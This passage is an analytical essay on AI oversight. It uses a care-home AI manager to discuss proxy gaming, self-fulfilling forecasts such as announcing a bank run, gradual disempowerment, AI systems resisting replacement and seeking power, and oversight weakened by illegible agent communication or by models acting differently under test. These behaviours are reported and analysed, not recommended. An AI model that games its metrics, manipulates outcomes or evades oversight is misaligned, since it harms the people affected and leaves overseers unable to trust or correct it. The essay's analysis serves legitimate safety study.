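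Christiano accepts more of this than the post might suggest. In the same thread, he says his median outcome is that people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they fail, he expects them to prevent the obvious disasters for a long time. A system learning to tamper with its sensors would usually leave hints that a weaker AI could catch. He worries instead about cases where the sensor video still looks fine and people couldn't understand the facts that would reveal the problem.

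Checking is also a problem for Shulman's plan. Another commenter pointed out that a partly aligned system asked to fix alignment might aim at the wrong thing unless people can check its solutions. An AI inspector could easily report that the care home's residents never stand up, but it would be much less useful if only other AI systems trained in the same way could judge its report.

Christiano thinks people could not simply reverse course later, mainly because AI systems would have too much power. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people had delegated their work. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to replace them. He has also written that the problem would become permanent mainly through AI systems seeking power against people's wishes. Part I of the post therefore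 depends a good deal on Part II, which is about AI systems that seek and keep influence, because a system that games a proxy but would let people switch it off is a much smaller problem.

### From ordinary harm to catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could lead to catastrophe without any system seizing power. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well because they depend on them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Governments need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and listen to them. Oil states, which can fund themselves from exports, tend to be less accountable to their citizens. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, every state could become somewhat less accountable for the same reason.

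Fixing one institution can put more strain on another. If machines take people's jobs, the government can tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income. But then people get their income from a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers also have more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

People might remain rich but lose their say over what happens, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and energy because AI systems outbid them for land and other resources. Clarke's list of possible outcomes is wider, ranging from slow extinction to a world much better than today's that still falls short of what it could have been.

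Simplification could play a part in this, although the argument doesn't depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues imagine laws that suit machines better than the people who have to obey them, and governments that bypass human input because they see it as a source of error and delay. People are slow, inconsistent and hard to predict, so removing them from decisions would make an institution more legible to an AI system and easier for it to run, but it would also remove the people who oversee the AI.

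Other writers disagree about how much the argument has to assume. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that competition isn't necessary, because even a single AI system that cared about human welfare could find it rational to take away people's power to overrule it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios are unrealistically simple because they leave out how societies absorb new technology. This criticism seems too sweeping, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, voting and culture at length. But while they show how those defences could fail, they offer little evidence about how often that would happen.

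*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a harm as a catastrophe only if people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic way of regaining it. England's window tax did harm for generations, but it wasn't a catastrophe in this sense because Parliament could still repeal it. Keeping care home residents in chairs isn't one either, as long as the owners can dismiss the manager and hire nurses.

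But those nurses have to exist, and Clarke worries that once AI systems do most of the work of doctors and lawyers, societies will close the schools that train people for those jobs, leaving nobody able to take over. The harm is more likely to stay ordinary if people keep these skills, if some places don't use the same systems, and if someone outside the systems can see what is going wrong and has the authority to stop it.

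Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and insisting that people can understand what AI systems produce. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because companies would gain from evading them and countries that gave up the benefits could fall behind. They also want governments to measure how much influence people still have, partly by tracking the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. A government under pressure to improve that figure could pass very short laws and let an AI system fill in the details.

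## When a scored system gains from a simpler world

If a care home manager is scored on how often residents fall, the manager's score improves when residents stay in their chairs. School algebra can show how large this kind of gain can be and what it depends on. The easiest case to work through is a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy, which sounds like one of the safest goals to set.

### A forecaster that can move the odds

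Suppose an AI system forecasts the probability that a particular resident will fall this month, and the owners grade it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A fall counts as 1 and no fall as 0, so a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the resident falls and 0.49 if she doesn't.

If the true chance of a fall is q and the forecast is p, the expected loss is

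q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting, and it disappears when p equals q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The second term, q(1 − q), is the penalty an honest forecaster still expects because the outcome is uncertain. It is 0.25 when q is 0.5, and 0.09 when q is 0.9.

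A forecaster with no influence over the resident can only reduce the first term. One that can influence her could have the floors waxed, and if that raised her chance of falling from 50% to 90%, its expected loss would drop by 64%, from 0.25 to 0.09. Lowering the chance to 10% would give the same expected loss, whether the manager did it with physiotherapy or by keeping her in a chair.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this. If we flip the sign so that higher is better, an honest forecaster's expected Brier score is q² − q, a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at q = 0.5. A curve is convex if it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery proved in 2007 that every proper scoring rule has a convex curve. For any fixed forecast, plotting the expected score against the true chance gives a straight line, which touches the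 curve where the forecast equals the true chance. An honest forecast always has the best expected score only if the curve never dips below any of these lines, which means it is convex.

Under any proper scoring rule, the expected score for an honest forecast is a convex function of the event's probability, so over any range of probabilities it is highest at one of the ends. If a forecaster can set the probability of an event anywhere between 30% and 80%, it can always do at least as well at 30% or 80% as anywhere in between.

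### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster with no direct control over events can still change them if people act on its forecasts. A prediction that changes the outcome it predicts is called performative. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made reliable economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described.

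Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that a forecast can come true even when publishing it changes the outcome. The argument can be drawn in a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. If the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, its line runs unbroken from the left edge to the right and has to meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point the forecast equals the outcome it causes. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

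A fixed point can exist without being the forecast that scores best. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. The formula they chose for the readers' response has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Applying the Brier score to it gives these results:

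| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The system scores best by announcing that a bank run is certain. This slightly overstates the danger and very probably ruins the bank. The system could have honestly forecast a 10% chance, which would have left the bank fairly safe.

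The bank is not a freak case. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the response to forecasts is smooth and otherwise random, under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% is almost never a fixed point. For the Brier score with two outcomes, a little calculus gives the size of the error at such a forecast:

p − q = s(p − ½)

Here s is the forecaster's influence, or how many points the actual chance moves for each point added to the forecast. When s is positive, the forecaster exaggerates away from 50%. For example, if the honest forecast is 70% and s is 0.2, the best-scoring forecast is about 77%, while the actual chance rises only to about 71%. Exaggerating lowers the expected loss only slightly, from 0.210 to 0.207. Since p is never more than ½ away from the middle, the error can't exceed half of s, so a forecaster with little influence has little reason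 to mislead.

The errors grow as influence increases. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the truth, about the same as moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. These were toy models, so the figure is weak evidence of how far a real forecaster would stray.

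### Two outcomes and three

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, for a forecast with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some scoring rule will keep the error as small as anyone wants. Under a general scoring rule, the error equals the forecaster's influence multiplied by the slope of the score's curve and divided by how sharply the curve bends. They used exponential curves, which can bend as sharply as we like relative to their slope at every point.

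The paper proves that every rule that fixes this problem makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. An AI system trained this way could become much worse at forecasting events that are about as likely as not.

The repair also makes forecasts honest, but they can still cause harm. In the bank example, a repaired rule would still give the highest expected score at one end of the range of fixed points, the forecasts that are accurate once announced. If the expected score rises with the chance of a run, the forecaster will announce 90%, more or less truthfully, and there will probably be a run.

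With three outcomes (the bank survives, fails or gets a government rescue), no proper scoring rule can push the error below a certain level for every possible response. When influence is small, that level is roughly proportional to it. Three-outcome forecasts fill a triangle, rather than a line as two-outcome forecasts do, so the forecaster can also move sideways across the slope of the score. To discourage that, the score's contour lines would have to curve tightly everywhere, like those around a small pit on a map, but contours far from the bottom of the pit are necessarily too wide to curve tightly.

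### Learning and steering

A company that predicts what its users will do has the same two ways to reduce its error as the forecaster in the care home. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate them by comparing the model a company uses now, φ, with a new one, θ. Write R(φ, θ) for the new model's average error on people as they behave under the current model. After the company switches and people have responded, the new model's error is

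PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The two R(φ, θ) terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition, but it usefully divides the error into two parts. The first term is the error on people as they are today, which the company can reduce by learning more about them. The bracket is the change in error caused by people responding to the new model. Reducing error through the bracket is called steering. For instance, a video platform could steer by rewarding creators whose videos are all much alike, so that their audiences become easier to predict.

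Let θ_SL be the model that does best on today's data, and θ_PO the one that does best after people have responded. Then

PR(θ_PO) ≤ PR(θ_SL).

The company picks θ_PO because it has the lowest final error of all the available models, including θ_SL. Being able to steer therefore never lowers the company's accuracy and may raise it. The inequality doesn't show whether the users gain or lose.

It also doesn't tell us how much the company gains, which depends on what the paper calls performative power, P. To find it, take each action open to the company, work out how far it would change each person's data on average, and use the largest result. Suppose the most disruptive action would change four viewers' weekly viewing by 0, 1, 2 and 5 hours. Then P is 2 hours. The paper proves that

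PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP,

where L is the most the error can change for each unit of change in the data. If L is 1 and P is 0.02, steering can reduce the error by at most 0.08. A company that can hardly change people may as well just learn about them.

Competition reduces performative power. In a simplified model where two companies offer equally good services and people can switch freely, Hardt and colleagues found that each company's performative power falls to zero unless the companies collude. The result depends on that freedom to switch, and a frail resident can't easily move to another home when the manager changes the lunch arrangements.

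Steering has a drawback for the company too. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model trained on a sample of people will work on everyone else when its predictions change how people behave. It finds that the more a model changes the people it learns from, the weaker the guarantee that what it has learned holds elsewhere. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite. For example, drivers testing a route app in San Francisco might all follow its predictions while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area all defy them.

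The paper illustrates this with German records on 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and the training, if it works, makes the predictions wrong. Within 14 days, at least one recorded detail had changed for 1,816 people, or 3%. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the whole population would be at most 0.30 higher than its error on the sample, on a scale where a coin-flip forecast scores 0.69. Sampling accounted for only 0.01 of that margin, and the 3% whose details changed accounted for the other 0.29.

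That is an upper limit, and the actual error may be much smaller. The trade-off might restrain a company that wants its model to work in new places, but it is less of a restraint on a care home manager whose forecasts cover only the forty residents it has already settled in their chairs. The German example also shows that changing people can be the purpose of a prediction, since a job centre aims to find work for the people it expects to stay unemployed.

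### What the proxy leaves out

Forecasters gain from making outcomes easier to predict. A manager scored on falls can also gain by neglecting whatever the score leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this second gain in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They proved that maximising a proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, and Neth built on this result.

Suppose staff at a care home spend x hours preventing falls and y hours helping residents get about, with x + y = 100. Let the home's value to its residents be √x + √y, so each extra hour on either task does less good than the one before. An even split gives √50 + √50, or about 14.1. A manager scored only on x will spend all 100 hours preventing falls, which gives √100 + √0, or 10.

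Squaring the value gives 100 + 2√(xy). This is more than 100 whenever x and y are both above zero, so any home that starts with some of each will end up worse off. But it may well improve first:

| Hours on preventing falls (x) | Hours on getting about (y) | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

An owner who started with the home in the top row would see real improvement for quite a while. Much of the damage comes late. Moving from 50 to 90 hours reduces the value to residents by about 1.5, and the last ten hours reduce it by another 2.6. Stopping a little short of the maximum would therefore avoid most of the harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among those that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises.

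Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content platform that cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, and the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the platform starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each of the other two, and none of the amounts can fall below zero. As it increases revenue and engagement, the sum of the four amounts rises from 17.6 to 20, when all four are equal, and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

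The losses can be much worse if the neglected features have no such floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the eventual harm has no limit if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and if at least one neglected feature can fall low enough. Neth finds this condition far too strong, but the smaller example with the square roots doesn't need it.

The same paper describes cases where optimising the proxy does help. If the system has to leave every unmeasured feature as it found it, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, but someone then has to protect features that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, as owners might start counting walks once walks became rare. This works if the system doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or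 stop them from changing the proxy.

A system can neglect the real goal even when the proxy includes it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that earns a large reward for reaching its goal and, by mistake, a small one for an intermediate step. After reaching the goal, the system must wait a very long time to earn anything again, so it gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step forever.

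### When the incentive disappears

The gains in these examples depend on three conditions:

- **Influence.** The system has to be able to change whatever it is scored on. If it can't, s and P are zero and an honest forecast is the best one.
- **A long enough horizon.** The reward has to include results that arrive after the influence has taken effect. Suppose a forecaster announces 100% for an event with even odds, which costs it an extra 0.25, and this makes similar events 90% certain in future, which saves it 0.16 each time. The trick pays only if at least two of those later forecasts count.
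- **Training that rewards influence.** The training process has to favour versions of the system that change the world in useful ways over versions that don't.

AI safety researchers have argued mostly about training. In October 2019 Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine, and its readers debated whether such a machine would learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, thought it wouldn't by default, because it would model itself like any other object and couldn't use its own answer while still working it out.

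Lukas Finnveden replied that he and Maxwell were imagining different kinds of training. If the machine learns from a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, its predictions can't affect those outcomes, and Maxwell is probably right. If it makes predictions about the real world and the trainers score it on what happens next, training will favour versions that find self-fulfilling predictions. Finnveden added that people might set up the second kind while believing they had set up the first.

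Steven Byrnes developed the case for fixed data in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). He uses "postdiction" to mean guessing something that has already happened. For example, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to guess the next word in texts that people had mostly written years earlier. No guess could change those words, so the training did not reward the model for manipulating anyone.

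The protection fails if the predictions leak before the outcome is settled. Byrnes imagines people secretly reading a system's predictions about share prices and trading on them. Suppose that, as a result, prices often rise when the system predicts a fall, but seldom fall when it predicts a rise. The system will gradually stop predicting falls. It has then made its predictions come true without aiming to, and without any information that people were reading them.

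In a model Vanessa Kosoy described in the comments on Maxwell's post, the world also becomes simpler even though the machine isn't rewarded for influencing it. The outcome is either A or B. If the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1%. If it predicts B, B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect, and it predicts each outcome as often as it estimates that outcome to occur. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so it raises its estimate for B slightly. Kosoy showed that it ends up predicting B practically always, and the world becomes perfectly predictable.

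The model doesn't determine how soon this would happen, and the speed depends heavily on how the machine is trained. If the machine gives every past round equal weight, halving the share of A predictions takes about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many rounds as it has already played. If the trainers instead retrain it each time on a large batch of only the latest outcomes, the share halves after 69 retrainings. The drift also requires predictions of A to fail sometimes. If both predictions always came true, the machine wouldn't drift towards B, even if B were much easier to forecast in detail.

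People can speed up this sort of drift. Demski describes someone who keeps asking the machine what they will do and then tends to do it. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next predictions work even better as suggestions. The person's life becomes more predictable without the person intending it or the machine optimizing for it.

Ordinary retraining can also produce a very different forecast from maximising the score. Suppose the newspaper's AI repeatedly replaces its last forecast with the chance of a run which that forecast produced. If it starts at 50%, the next forecast is 47.6%, and the forecasts keep falling until they settle at 10%. If it starts above 60%, they move to 90%. Both end points are fixed points, where the forecast matches the chance of a run it produces, so the starting forecast determines whether the bank ends up with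 a 10% or a 90% chance of a run. The forum post *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* extends this idea to training methods that ignore a forecast's effect on the world, and suggests they could be safer if there is only one fixed point and it is safe.

How the system learns from its score also matters. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's calculations to find how each setting affected the error. Byrnes points out that backpropagation follows only the calculations the designers intended. If a system happened to raise its score by corrupting the computer memory that held it, trial-and-error learning would strengthen that behavior because it keeps whatever raises the score, but backpropagation would have no particular tendency to do so.

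In the comments, one critic objected that a system could still plan to change the world even if its training never rewarded this, because a system that plans might be a simpler solution to the training task than one that doesn't. Byrnes doubted it, since guessing words that are already on the page doesn't require acting in the world, but he called his own argument a low-confidence hunch. Neither argument is much reassurance about the care home manager, because it acts in the home, and if its trainers reward it for a low fall count each quarter, its training directly favours whatever lowers the count.

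## The case for keeping the world legible

If the owners of the care home stopped counting falls, the AI manager would gain nothing by keeping residents in chairs. But it could then cut the night staff, and the owners might not notice that falls had doubled. Defenders of legibility think such unnoticed harm is usually a bigger danger than harm done to improve a measurement. Regulators mostly want the world to be legible to human overseers, while engineers often want it to be legible to machines, because their systems make fewer mistakes in tidy surroundings.

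### Seeing what needs correcting

In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting document, the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One principle is legibility, which in the report means presenting an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that operators, users and affected outsiders can understand.

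That goes further than keeping records. A log of everything the care home manager did would let an investigator reconstruct a bad week, but a resident's family would learn little from it. The contributors therefore want developers to provide a summary of the agent's plan, a record of the tools it used, and signs of whether it followed the rules. They also want the organisations that use agents to decide which important decisions people should hear about as they happen.

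An auditor who reads the manager's plan could well find a line about serving lunch at the armchairs so that fewer residents get up. An audit of the fall count would miss this. Nobody has to simplify the home to make this possible, because the principle applies to the manager and not to the residents.

The auditor would need to read more than one decision at a time. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers have to follow an agent's whole course of action, including why it brought in other agents or changed its plan after a failure. The manager might move lunch, cancel the walk and shorten the physiotherapy sessions, each for a reason that sounds sensible on its own. The plan also has to be truthful. The Singapore contributors cite Anthropic research that found a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

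Overseers also lack good ways to measure whether an AI system is safe. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, describe an urgent need for better measurement tools. Osborne explains in a personal statement, Future of Life Institute's *Maike Osborne*, that people are getting better at building AI systems faster than at measuring them. Capable observers disagree about what today's models can do, and the evidence is too thin to settle the disagreement. On the risk of losing control of AI, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Without better evidence, safety standards would have to rest on judgements that outsiders can't check.

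### What legible states do better

Scott's forests and villages show what can go wrong when a state makes its territory easier to read. Political scientists have since mostly found that legible states also do some things better.

In one of the main studies, published in 2017, Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measured legibility by how accurately censuses recorded people's ages. In an accurate census, about a fifth of ages end in 0 or 5. The share is higher where people don't know their age or officials guess it. *State capacity*, a post on the political science blog Broadstreet, explains that this bunching gives clues about how much a state knows about its people. Using 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012, Lee and Zhang found that states with more accurate age records were better at collecting taxes and providing public goods.

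Other evidence also supports keeping the world legible. Broadstreet describes a study which found that countries that already had a land register when they became democracies later provided better public goods. In *No taxation without informational foundation*, vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer combined statistics from many countries with histories of Argentina and Chile, and concluded that states with accurate information raise revenue more effectively.

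Some of this relationship probably runs in the other direction. Economic historians use the same bunching of ages to estimate how many people in a population were numerate, so a country may have accurate ages because it has good schools. A competent government can also run a good census for the same reasons it can run good hospitals. Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, Phillips compared different government records of the same schools and clinics and found, in preliminary results, that "not much" happened when one of them became legible.

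Better information can also shift power towards the people who hold it. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, explains that central rulers often left a region to local elites when they couldn't tell how much tax it could yield. Once rulers knew more, they could monitor those elites more closely and had more reason to replace them with the state's own agents. Whether that was good for ordinary people depended largely on whether they preferred to be taxed by local elites or by the state's agents.

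The census study is still useful evidence for overseers, because recording a woman's age correctly doesn't change it. The study supports legibility but not simplification. The land registers are a more awkward case, because a register like the one in Scott's village can take away the neighbours' grazing rights.

### When the overseer looks but doesn't see

Critics reply that measuring more may not improve oversight. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that the same competitive pressures shape both AI models and the tests used on them, so a model can behave very differently in a test than it does elsewhere. They want regulators to govern through inquiry instead of relying on benchmarks. In the care home, that might mean an inspector who turns up unannounced and asks why nobody is in the garden.

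But the inspector has to be good at the job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it. A nurse who has relied on the manager's summaries for five years might be slower to notice that a resident has stopped trying to stand. The Singapore contributors report a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people see so many permission requests that they start approving them without reading.

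These are good reasons to doubt that a dashboard amounts to oversight, but they don't justify showing the owners less. Mitchell and colleagues want designers to support the overseer's judgement and help people keep their skills, and both would be difficult if people couldn't see what the AI was doing.

### A society too complicated to follow

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, worries that AI will make the world too complicated, whereas Scott worried that officials would make it too simple. In a 2020 forum post, Critch imagined companies that had learned to build powerful AI systems that reliably do what their users want. The companies would face strong economic, social and political pressure to sell these systems, so a great many people and organisations would have one.

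Each system would then have to deal with all the others. Critch points out that two systems with slightly different aims make each other's environment more complex, and the effort of handling this leaves less for considering anyone else. He expects society to become far harder to understand unless people work very hard to keep its overall structure simple and legible. If they fail, they will struggle to hold the economy accountable for their happiness, or even their survival.

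Suppose the care home's manager agrees its rotas with a staffing agency's AI, which plans around a bus company's AI, which responds to fuel prices. Then the night nurse stops coming. Every system has done what its owner wanted, but the residents' families can't find out why she left or whom to complain to. Unlike in Christiano's scenario, where AI systems pursue the wrong goals, nobody here has set a bad goal, so giving the manager a better measure of care would not bring the nurse back.

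Critch thinks people would need algorithms to keep other algorithms accountable, because events would move too fast for human monitors. But he thinks leaving the design of such a system to future AI is a terrible idea, since people would then be less able to check whether the AI's answers made sense.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how part of this could happen through "legibility collapse". Agents that often work together may drift from ordinary language towards shorthand that is more efficient but that people can't read without special tools, even if the agents aren't trying to hide anything. On the open internet, no one is responsible for keeping their messages readable, so the drift could continue until an auditor opens the records and can't understand them.

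The problem would be worse if agents also built the places where they meet, such as marketplaces, directories of tools and systems for rating one another. These would be very legible to machines and nearly opaque to human overseers. Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed agents shaping their infrastructure this way at scale, but they point to early signs. They cite a study of tools that agents use through a common connection standard, in which the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. They also note that Anthropic's documentation for its Fable 5 model discusses illegible reasoning that appeared after training for performance. Both are what one would expect to see early in such a shift, though neither shows that people have lost track of anything important.

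As a remedy, Reid and colleagues suggest making agents attach a plain-language explanation to each message, but they admit that the explanation might not match the agent's real reasoning.

### Objections to keeping society simple

One commenter on Critch's post thought the answer was better AI for each user. If people's AI systems represent them well, those systems can also help them understand and influence society. This argument has some merit, since most people don't understand tax law but get by because they can hire an accountant.

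Critch replied that giving everyone more power to pursue their own aims doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might speed up its destruction. He wants transparent AI systems that outsiders can see are fair and beneficial. A small example in his favour is that if every driver gets a better route app, they may all turn down the same village street. The accountant is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because tax law stays fixed long enough for another accountant to check the first one's work.

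Legibility also has drawbacks. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers an AI system that governs better than people because it can think in ways they can't. If its makers restricted it to reasoning that people could follow, it would lose that advantage. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that oversight can be expensive and that it undermines the main reason for buying an agent, which is that it works on its own.

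The larger difficulty is deciding who gets to simplify society, and what they may leave out. Critch left the details for another article. If officials kept society simple by restricting how people live, they would repeat the mistakes that Scott described. They could instead restrict the machines, for example by requiring AI agents to use standard contracts in plain language. That would be somewhat less efficient, but it would leave the village street, the care home and everyone's surnames alone. Critch's argument is much more persuasive in this form, although it is a forecast with little evidence so far.

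### Building a place around a machine

Engineers like legible surroundings for a reason that has little to do with oversight. A machine with limited abilities can do very well in an environment built to suit it. We wash dishes with a simple machine in a sealed box, where racks hold the plates in reach of the water, rather than with a humanoid robot at the sink. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this enveloping, after the term in industrial robotics for the space within which a robot can work.

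Scott Robbins, another philosopher, turned this into an argument about safety in a 2020 paper. Many useful AI systems are black boxes, and Robbins thinks that demanding an explanation for each of their decisions would mean giving up many of their benefits. He would rather confine them to settings where they can work without hurting anyone. To do that, people need to know five things about a system: what data it learned from, what inputs it takes, what it is for, what outputs it can produce and where its boundaries lie. We don't need explanations for what a dishwasher does, for example, because we know what it can do and that it can't leave the kitchen.

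AI agents also seem to do best where their work can be clearly checked. Reid and colleagues say agents are unusually strong in software engineering because programs can test the results and mistakes show up quickly. Law is harder for them because a qualified person has to judge the work.

OpenAI has taken this idea a long way. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a team at the company that started with an empty code repository in late August 2025. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote all of the code, tests and documentation, directed by three engineers at first and later by seven. After five months, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 changes. Lopopolo estimates that writing the product by hand would have taken ten times as long, though nobody tried it for comparison. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

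Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to Codex's environment rather than to Codex itself. The agent could use only what it could access while working. That excluded decisions made in chat threads and knowledge the engineers hadn't written down, so the team began recording both in the repository. They tried a single large instruction file, but it went out of date and took up context needed for the task. A file of about 100 lines that pointed to other documents worked better. They also gave Codex access to the running application's screens and logs so that it could check its own changes.

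Then they made the code more uniform. Every part of the product had to use the same sequence of layers, and automatic checks rejected anything that didn't, with error messages that included instructions for fixing it. The team favoured old and "boring" technologies because agents handle them more easily. They sometimes had Codex rewrite part of a public software library because that took less effort than working around code it couldn't inspect.

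Even so, Codex copied bad patterns from one part of the repository to another. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up these patterns. They later wrote their preferences down as rules and set other Codex tasks to look for violations and propose fixes. A person can review most of these fixes in under a minute.

Lopopolo does not know whether the structure of a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years. He is also unsure where human judgement helps most and how the arrangement will change as models improve. The first worry deserves the most attention, because uniform surroundings can do well for a long time before they fail, as the spruce did. He also warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment in their surroundings.

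### Readable by whom?

Lopopolo says the team organised the repository to be legible to Codex first. They accept code that looks odd to people if it is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents. Some of this also helps human overseers. The written plans and record of past decisions would help a new engineer, who might never have found the same information in a chat thread.

But people don't have to review the changes, and agents now do almost all of the reviewing. To read a million lines in five months, each of seven engineers would have to read more than 1,000 lines every working day. The repository is therefore probably quite readable but mostly unread by people. The code has become much more legible to machines, but human oversight of it depends on how good the agents' reviews are. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* identifies the same problem with auditing agents at scale,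 since auditors may need AI to help them and somebody then has to check that AI.

Robbins's approach avoids some of this by limiting what the machine can do, but it works only if the setting stays as people knew it, as a dishwasher's does. Agents can behave differently when other agents are involved, or when they recognise a test. The setting can also change. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that books reservations and passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of rivals. Six months later, it is competing with dozens of rivals for scarce slots, and the old test results are a poor guide to how it will behave. It is also hard to write down the inputs, purpose and boundaries of a general-purpose language model, because people buy it to do things that nobody listed.

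### Who pays for the rebuilding

A household that buys a dishwasher has to keep its delicate glasses out of the machine, but it also gets the clean plates. OpenAI's engineers likewise follow rules they made themselves, in a repository nobody used before they arrived. Neither case involves much conflict, so both are poor guides to places where people already live.

The historian Peter Norton has described how American car clubs and dealers campaigned in the 1920s to change who belonged on streets where people had long walked and played. They promoted the word "jaywalker" and rules that sent pedestrians to marked crossings. Streets became more predictable for drivers, but much of the inconvenience fell on people who didn't own a car. Floridi sees a similar risk that people will end up adapting to AI because that is the easiest way to make it work.

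Imagine the care home buys robots to deliver meals. They need clear corridors, so the manager takes away the armchairs where residents used to rest on the way to the dining room. The home saves on wages, but a resident who could manage the walk with one stop now eats in her room. The change doesn't help an inspector see any more of what goes on in the home.

The two kinds of legibility seem to differ roughly in who bears the burden. When a regulator demands that an AI system explain itself, most of the burden falls on the company that makes or uses it. Much of it can fall on whoever was already there when a company rebuilds a place so that its AI can read it. A company left to itself will therefore tend to do too little explaining and too much rebuilding. If the home's owners had to leave the armchairs where they were, they would have to pay for a robot that could steer around them.

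## The case that AI can judge what has not been simplified

Some writers hope that AI will reduce the need to simplify the world in order to oversee it. Officials simplified forests, villages and surnames partly because a few people with ledgers could not take in anything more complicated. If an AI system can read free text about millions of people, including the context and the exceptions, overseers have much less reason to want such simplification.

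The care home's owners score the manager on falls partly because a count takes a few seconds to read. If staff wrote 100 words about each of the 40 residents on each of three daily shifts, they would produce about 1.1 million words a quarter, which would take an owner about 73 hours to read. A language model could read the notes far faster and point out that nobody has mentioned the garden since March.

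### Thick description

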